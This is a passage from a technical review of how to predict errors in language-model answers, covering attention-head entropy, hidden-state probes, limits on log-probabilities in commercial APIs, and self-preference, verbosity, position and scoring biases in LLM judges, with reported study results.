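Entropy can also describe what happens inside the network. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, each of which computes, for every token, a set of weights that determine how much the other tokens in the text so far contribute to processing it. The weights add up to 1, so they can be concentrated or spread out like token probabilities. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, measure the spread with a variant called 2-Rényi entropy:

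H = −log(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_T²)

where a₁ to a_T are the weights. Four equal weights give 2 bits, while one weight of 0.97 and three of 0.01 give 0.09 bits. Averaging over the tokens of the question or the answer leaves one number per head. A logistic regression then learns from labelled answers which heads matter, with a penalty that sets the influence of most heads to zero.

Ostmeier and colleagues tested five Qwen3 and Llama models on trivia, on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and on medical exam questions. Their method, which measures how spread out attention is, had an average AUROC of 0.88 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.76 when they came from different ones. A rival method that tracks where attention goes scored 0.86 and 0.70. With questions from a different dataset, the score for the two Llama models fell sharply,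 to 0.68.

Within a dataset, attention-head entropy beat untrained signals such as token entropy and token probability, leading the best of them by 0.07 to 0.21. Part of that lead may come from the labels, since the regression used up to 50,000 labelled answers per dataset and token entropy needs none. The regression's performance levelled off at around 10,000 labelled answers, which is still a large number for many organisations to collect.

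Attention weights over the question alone, before the model had written anything, gave an average AUROC of 0.74. A system could use this score to send hard questions to a stronger model without first generating a poor answer. But like a confidence estimate given before answering, the score can't account for mistakes in the answer.

### Hidden-state probes

At every layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. Training the probe doesn't change the model, and running it adds little computation because the model has already computed the hidden states.

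*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, which is similar to such probes but larger, with about 5 million parameters. It uses the final layer's hidden states and the attention weights over the entire question and answer. It compresses these to a fixed size, so it runs in about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length. A separate scoring model with 8 billion parameters took 0.9 seconds for answers of up to 12,000 tokens and 2.5 seconds for answers of up to 24,000.

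Their comparison included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an outside judge. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

| Model that wrote the answers | Token entropy | Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct version | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Gnosis beat token entropy for every model, and usually beat the Gemini judge too. Gemini did better on the smallest model's trivia answers, and on GPT-OSS 20B's answers to competition mathematics (0.92 against 0.85) and the academic questions of MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.75). Gnosis had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the model it was scoring, but some of that advantage remains when it scores a different model. When Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to the thinking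 version of Qwen3-4B, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.86, only 0.03 below that of a Gnosis trained on the larger model.

Reading the whole answer seems to help. For Qwen3-1.7B, Gnosis scored 0.95 on mathematics and 0.87 on trivia, while a simpler probe scored 0.86 and 0.71. Gnosis uses attention weights as well as hidden states, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

### A detected error and a wrong answer

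A probe predicts whatever its training labels record, which may differ from correctness. Goel and colleagues showed this with arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong value, such as one ten times too large, and let the model continue. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, learned to tell the altered problems from the intact ones. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for all five model configurations, and above 0.91 for types of error missing from its training data.

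The models' output gave little sign of the planted errors. The best token-probability feature for each model had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69, and maximum entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for the ordinary instruct models reported. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models used only the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. The paper uses the term "knowing-saying gap" for this difference between what the hidden states reveal and what the model expresses.

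Yet the same probe, which could detect a wrong number in the text, could not predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). When the model redid the altered step, the probe flagged an error on 32% to 39% of the problems, down from nearly all, but accuracy did not improve by a similar amount.

This doesn't contradict the results for Gnosis, which was trained on correctness labels. Goel and colleagues trained their probe to detect planted errors, then tested whether it could predict wrong answers. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the intact problems in ordinary mode, so many of their failures had nothing to do with the planted error. A developer who wants to predict wrong answers should therefore train and test the probe on answer correctness.

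### What a judge's activations add to its score

The judge also has hidden states, which may contain more information than the score it gives. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They recorded the hidden states just before each rating and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected a few dozen features that distinguished the summaries experts considered good from those they considered bad, and trained probes on 1,280 summaries to predict the expert ratings.

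The table shows agreement with the experts on the remaining 320 summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3 score | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5 score | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
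| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe agreed better than the judge's own score did in seven of the eight cases, although its two small leads on relevance could be due to chance. The exception was consistency as judged by Gemma 3, and consistency is the criterion closest to factual correctness.

The fluency result may be partly due to the prompt, which told the judges to look for formatting problems. All the summaries were in lower case, which the experts may not have penalised. The probes were also trained on expert ratings, while the judges were not. To adjust for this, Haldar and colleagues fitted a model to the judges' output scores using the same ratings. This improved the scores, but the probes still did better.

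A self-judge that scores poorly may therefore still have the information it needs to judge, but lose some of it before giving a verdict. However, the experiment used quality ratings of summaries from other, older systems, so it doesn't show whether the same holds when a model checks if its own answers are correct.

### What commercial services return

Most of the experiments above used open models, whose users can read every probability and hidden state. Commercial services return much less, and often return no token probabilities for the strongest models.

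OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lets developers request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers cannot get token probabilities from those two. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older families that answer without a separate reasoning phase.

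Even with reasoning switched off, a model may not return the log-probabilities of alternative tokens. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several earlier models this way, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All returned the log-probability of the token they had written, but most requests for two or more alternatives ended in a server error. One developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20. Sequence probability and minimum token probability need only the written token's probability, but entropy, the top-two margin, first-token confidence and P(True) all need the alternatives.

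Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, and was told this was intended for all 3.X models. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them at the time. Anthropic lets developers call Claude through software written for OpenAI's service, but its guide to that interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as ignored.

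Reasoning models would be harder to score even without these restrictions. A reasoning model works through the problem before writing its visible answer, so the result may already be settled by then. The answer's tokens can then all have probabilities near 1, as the tokens of a judge's verdict do after written reasoning. Any uncertainty would show up in the token probabilities of the reasoning, so a developer would need those too. The developer can get them from an open model, along with the activations that attention-head entropy and hidden-state probes require. With a closed reasoning model, the developer can use only stated confidence, plain-text verdicts and agreement between repeated answers.

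## Whether a model is too lenient with its own answers

A model's verdicts on its own answers predict errors only if the model rejects some of the wrong ones. Many models used as judges score their own answers higher than those of other models, as Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023, but their answers may actually be better. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an independent estimate of the answers' quality.

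### Why a score gap is not proof

Suppose model A judges its own answers and model B's, and marks 80% of its own and 60% of B's as correct. The table shows three invented situations that would each produce these marks.

| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that A marks correct | 80% | 60% |
| True share if A judges fairly | 80% | 60% |
| True share if A favours itself | 65% | 60% |
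| True share if A is lenient with everyone | 65% | 45% |

If A judges fairly, the 20-point gap is entirely due to a difference in the quality of the answers. If A is lenient with both models, it overrates both sets of answers by 15 points, which makes it a poor judge but isn't self-preference. A shows self-preference only if it overrates its own answers more than B's.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model pick the better of two answers to the same question, one of which it wrote. To correct for differences in answer quality, they also have three models from other families choose between the two answers. The combined choice of these three models, called the gold judgement, is an independent estimate of which answer is better. The DBG score ("difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is the share of comparisons the model's answers win when it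 judges them itself, minus the share they win under the gold judgement.

These are the results for four models on 500 general requests, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct always writing the other answer:

| Judge | Wins under the gold judgement | Wins when judging itself | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 54.5% | 52.3% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.2% | 62.8% | 2.6 |
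| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.0% | 53.8% | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4% | 93.0% | 0.6 |

The results for Qwen2.5-72B show why the correction is necessary. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons, but they won even more often under the gold judgement. Without the correction, Qwen would seem to show self-preference, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues derive the DBG score from a simple model of the judge's choice. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, and b the judge's bias towards its own. The judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the logistic function used earlier for P(True). An unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(δ), so

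DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The same bias has a larger effect when the answers are close in quality. A bias of b = 0.5 raises the judge's chance of preferring its own answer from 50% to 62% if the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only from 95% to 97% if its own is much better (δ = 3). QwQ-32B won 92.4% of its comparisons under the gold judgement, so its low DBG score is weak evidence that it is unbiased.

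The gold judgement is itself imperfect. On 100 requests, it agreed with human annotators about the better answer 74% of the time.

In these tests, larger models usually had lower DBG scores. Among the Qwen2.5-Instruct models, the score fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. But a small model can get a high score just by judging badly. If its answers should win 8% of comparisons and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers half the time and score 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own work.

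### How much survives a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate self-preference from bad judging. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for it. Then they replaced that answer with another model's bad answer to the same question and asked the judge again. If the judge errs only because the question is hard, it should be about equally likely to vote for either bad answer, so only the extra probability of voting for its own counts as self-preference.

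The table gives some of the results for MATH500 and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Judge | Questions | Vote for its own bad answer | Excess over another model's bad answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH500 | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |

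Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the old methods exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The remaining effect was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and tended to be greater in larger models. Some of these estimates rest on few cases because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had only 20 wrong answers on MATH500.

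This result matters more for ranking models than for predicting errors. A leaderboard is unfair if the judge favours its own answers over a competitor's equally bad ones, but a developer who wants to catch errors has a problem whenever the judge prefers a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own bad answers 65% of the vote, and about 42 of those 65 percentage points would have gone to another model's bad answers too.

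Some models undervalue their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked 20 models to compare their own answers with others that two separate models had scored as about equal in quality. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons between other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured the others. The scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

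Newer models also differ widely in how much they favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors, then had each model score and rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed a review by doctors, so a model's judgement of its own answers can be compared only with the other models' judgements.

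Their scores and rankings sometimes disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra may score all answers strictly and still rank its own first. Someone checking a single answer has only the score, so a model's preference for its own answers in rankings is a poor guide to how lenient that score will be.

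### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in 2024 that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In their tests on news summaries, models better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, describe the relationship as a linear correlation. A correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because a distinctive style could make text both easier to recognise and more appealing to the model.

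Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed another explanation, which doesn't require a model to recognize its own text. They found that language models rated text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigned high probability, more highly than human raters did. This was true whether or not the judge had written the text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for low-perplexity text would look like self-preference.

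If this explanation is right, a self-judge score partly repeats information the developer already has. The same model writes and judges the answer, so the answer's perplexity for the judge is close to the perplexity the developer can compute from the original token probabilities. The two may differ slightly because the judge prompt adds other text before the answer. Perplexity is also closely related to token entropy, which is the expected value of −log p for the next token. For an answer sampled at temperature 1, the average −log p therefore tends to be close to the mean token entropy.

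A simple formula shows what this would mean for error prediction. Suppose

judge score = a × c + b × ℓ

where c is what the judge finds out by checking the answer, and ℓ is the answer's average log-probability. A predictor that already uses ℓ gains only from c. If a were 0, the judge score would still predict errors as well as ℓ does, but it would add nothing to ℓ. An outside judge assigns its own probabilities to the tokens, so even a preference for familiar text could add some information in its case.

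The evidence that familiarity explains self-preference is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was related to a model's ability to recognise its own output and to output length, but less to perplexity.

Chae and colleagues tried to remove writing style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Each model had recognisable habits in what it chose. But they found no self-preference in the average score after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. They conclude that familiarity is unlikely to be a major cause of self-preference. However, none of the judges had written the sentences,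 so the experiment tests familiarity with choices more than with wording. It doesn't show whether a judge favours an answer made of tokens it finds probable.

### When the model's own answer is wrong

Leniency harms the ranking of answers if it raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of correct ones. A self-judge scores only its own answers, so if leniency raised every score by the same amount, the order of the answers and the AUROC would stay the same. The scores would be too high, but a developer could compensate by raising the threshold for accepting an answer.

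Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested whether models are too lenient with their own answers to questions about medical images. Six small open models that can read images answered questions from five datasets. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

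To test whether the models were especially lenient with their own errors, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. They collected 122,364 verdicts and used a statistical model to adjust for how readily each judge accepted wrong answers in general and how easily each model's errors passed as correct. All six models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models.

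The table gives the odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the probability of accepting an answer divided by the probability of rejecting it. An odds ratio of 2 means that these odds are twice as high for a model's own errors as for other models' errors. The last column converts each ratio into the percentage of its own errors that a judge would accept if it accepted half of the other models' errors.

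| Judge | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |

In a second test, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the models accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, by an average of about 18 percentage points. They also accepted their own correct answers more often, by about 10 points. The difference between these two gaps, which measures extra leniency towards errors, was about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 12. It varied widely between models. For Phi-4-Multimodal the estimate was in the opposite direction,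 but it was too uncertain to count as a real difference.

Much of this leniency may come from the model repeating its mistakes when it judges, rather than from a bias toward its own text. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error in 79% of cases. A model that misreads an image while answering is likely to misread it again while judging.

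This may also explain why the effect looks larger here than in the work of Roytburg and colleagues, whose judges always saw a better answer next to the bad one. Jin's judges had nothing to compare the answer with, as is usual when a model judges its own answers. But they were small models, and in a smaller comparison they accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The 71% acceptance rate may therefore be too high for other subjects.

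Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, using criteria that a program could check. They divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge predicted whether a program would pass particular tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS 120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B.

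GPT-5's ratio is partly due to the difficulty of the problems it fails. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio ranged from 7 to 15, except in the easiest group, where it was 0. A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean many mistakes, since GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on 97% of tests overall. On simple instructions such as "no commas", its ratio was 1.5 and was not statistically significant. As with the medical images, repeated misunderstanding could explain the results for programs, because a model that misreads the task may write the wrong program and then judge it by the same misreading.

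### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues also tested whether a label alone changes the score. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when it wasn't told who had made them. The judge then scored each one three more times with the label "your own selection" and three more times with a label attributing it to another language model. Half of the labels were false.

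Judges scored selections an average of 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when the selections were labelled as their own, regardless of who had really made them. All ten judges showed this effect. Six raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another's.

The effect was less uniform when the same models judged research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Neither task had a correct answer, so the effect on True/False verdicts may differ in size. It may be weaker, since *Self-Attribution Bias* found a smaller and less consistent effect on question answering.

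If every prompt contains the same label, its average effect on the score is the same for all answers and doesn't change how they rank. The label becomes a problem when a developer sets a threshold using scores from one wording and applies it to scores from another.

### Remedies for a single answer

Hiding authorship is easy, even when there is only one answer to grade. The prompt can ask whether "the proposed answer" is correct instead of "your answer", in a new conversation where the answer doesn't appear as the model's own message. This avoids the labelling effect but leaves most self-preference in place. When Ansari and colleagues added the names of the models to the answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the judges had already favoured their own answers without seeing names.

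Paraphrasing changes the style as well. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style before the judge compared them. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. A developer could paraphrase a single answer, but this requires an extra call, and the rewrite might introduce an error or correct one. It also wouldn't help if the model rates the false claim as true however it is worded. If judges do favour probable wording, a paraphrase by another model could make the judge score less dependent on the original token probabilities, and so more useful in combination with them. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

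Roytburg and colleagues found that having the judge reason before giving its verdict reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in others, especially for Qwen models. Yang and colleagues got better results by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. But the method needs two answers, so it can't be used when the model's own answer is the only one.

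A different model can judge a single answer and doesn't necessarily share the mistakes of the model that wrote it. In the balanced test by Jin and colleagues, judges accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct answers. Having another of the six models judge the answers should therefore reduce how often wrong answers are accepted more than it reduces how often correct ones are.

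The outside judge should preferably come from a different model family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this figure includes each model's preference for its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates family preference from self-preference by never letting a judge score its own output. It also cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so a judge from a different family isn't necessarily independent.

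A panel can reduce the influence of any one judge. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from different families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. A panel can also grade a single answer, but each judge adds another model call, and the members may still share a false belief.

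If no second model is available, the developer can ask the same model to check something more specific. Jin and colleagues got worse results when the model simply solved the problem again. When they accepted an answer whenever the new solution agreed with it, they accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

Their alternative, MirageCheck, uses the new solution only to decide what to check in the image. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the model writes a neutral question about which side the shadow is on. In a new conversation, it looks at the image and answers that question without seeing either answer. It then receives its written observation and the two answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The original answer stays accepted only if the observation supports it.

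MirageCheck reduced the self-judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers from over 70% to 40%. The reported averages imply that its acceptance rate for correct answers also fell, from about 84% to 62%. For an accept-or-reject verdict, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It rose from 0.56 to 0.61, but MirageCheck required four more calls for every answer the self-judge had first accepted.

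## How length, order and wording distort judge scores

Judges respond to features of an answer that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its length, tone and formatting. Some of these distortions only make all scores too high or too low, but others change how the answers rank, which harms error prediction more.

### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. Researchers can measure it by padding an answer without adding content and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) prompted a model to add relevant but redundant sentences. One padded solution calculates the price of a pen with phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "quite simply", and still reaches the answer of one dollar. Researchers can also compare the judge's preferences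 with differences in length between unaltered answers. This takes less work, but a correlation doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may really be better.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 preferred longer answers of comparable quality. This preference affected AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks models by how often a GPT-4 judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could improve its result just by writing more. The baseline, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

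Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(m + i + φ × tanh(d / s))

Here σ is the logistic function, m is the difference between the two models, i adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of length differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word has less effect as the gap grows. Setting d to 0 removes the length term and gives the predicted preference at equal length.

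Suppose m is 0.2, i is 0, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.61 and the sum is 0.81, which gives a 69% chance of winning. At equal length, the length term is zero, so the sum is 0.2 and the chance is 55%. On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed the baseline's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

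However, length control can overcorrect, because a longer answer may win by containing more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an analysis that attributes most of the advantage of longer answers to this extra information. Overcorrection could also occur if a model cut off its answers to questions it handled badly, because the regression would attribute their low scores to length and adjust them upward. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the length term small.

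*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested filler and useful content separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was a version of the other expanded with filler to about 2.8 times the length, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, one answer was cut short. All five judges tested, including those that had favored the shorter answer in the first test, preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

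The newest judges tend to choose an answer less often when it is padded. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other, and padded either the clearer or the less clear answer. The table shows how much padding changed how often judges chose the padded answer, in percentage points.

| Judge | Less clear answer padded | Clearer answer padded |
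|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 |

The less clear answer rarely won even before it was padded, so padding could not reduce its wins by much. The small changes in the first column therefore don't show that these judges ignore padding. The prompt told the judges to disregard length, but some of the penalty may be fair, because padding also makes a clear answer less clear. That reason would not justify a penalty if the judges were asked only about correctness. Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons, so the effect on single scores may differ.

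Other recent results disagree. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but only 57% when the models had to revise their summaries to fit a word limit. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no correlation between length difference and verdict (below 0.011) for any of 21 judges, though they used only one set of judging instructions. The size and even the direction of the effect therefore depend on the judge and the task, so a developer can't simply adopt a published correction.

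### Position bias in paired comparisons

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it sees first or second, and showing it the same pair in both orders reveals this. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, where judges compared summaries of an article, GPT-OSS 120B chose the same position both times, and so a different summary each time, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in up to 53%. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them.

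Position bias has become much weaker on some tasks. Lukassen and colleagues found that, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, swapping the answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. The difference was 21 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for the five judges from 2026. Position bias remains common where quality is a matter of taste. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers containing advertising, and their verdicts were inconsistent after a swap 31.4% of the time on average. Even the most stable judge was inconsistent 24.4% of the time.

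Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts but favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair of answers in both orders. Soumik keeps the winner if both verdicts agree and otherwise records a tie. If the judge returns probabilities, a developer can average them over the two orders. Either method doubles the number of calls.

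Even when a judge scores one answer alone, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can affect its choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a list of five scores, each with a description, and rotated the list so that a judge with no position preference would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last place 31% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B chose the first 28% of the time. Averaging the scores over a few random orders reduces the problem. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did.

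### A lean towards "correct"

Some judges accept most of what they check, whether or not it is valid. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checked feedback on 366 faulty programs by high school students. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. Rates of exactly 96% and 25% would give an AUROC of about 0.6, the average of the two.

A judge like this also makes a system look more accurate than it is. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones will accept about 58 of the 60 correct answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones, for an apparent accuracy of about 88% (87.6% before rounding). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that estimates the two acceptance rates from answers labelled by people. Here, subtracting 75% from 87.6% and dividing by the difference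 between the two rates (96% − 75%) gives the true accuracy of 60%. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the 30 wrong answers among those accepted.

Other judges flag too many sound responses. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether 2,675 responses contained claims that their source documents contradicted or didn't support. GPT-6 Sol missed only 5.9% of the faulty responses but wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for fixed verdicts instead of writing text, missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. Averaging the rates of correct verdicts on faulty and sound responses gives 82.7% for both judges, so the average doesn't show that they lean in opposite directions. A different threshold for flagging responses might correct either imbalance.

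### Harsh and bunched scores

Judges that score on a scale can give systematically lower scores than humans do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges with human raters on 258 essays by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. Three of the judges were language models and two were versions of Jev, which, like Decider, returns only probabilities. For each of the five, between 96.9% and 99.5% of errors were scores below the human label.

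The main version of Jev matched the human label only 13.4% of the time. Adding one level to all its scores raised this to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% agreement between the two human raters. Even without that change, its scores ranked the essays about as well as a single rater did, both with a rank correlation of 0.48. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded half-levels up in the human labels, which accounts for about 0.23 of Jev's average shortfall of 1.25 levels. Decider matched the labels 47% to 51% of the time without adjustment, so not all model judges score this low.

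The scores were also bunched at the low end. People gave 36.3% of their ratings at levels 4 and 5, but none of the five judges gave more than 4.2% there. Jev most often gave a 2 to work that people had rated 3, 4 or 5. Adding a level can't separate a good essay from a mediocre one if both received a 2. Weighting each score by its probability, where the judge provides one, can break some of these ties.

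### Hedges, tone and formatting

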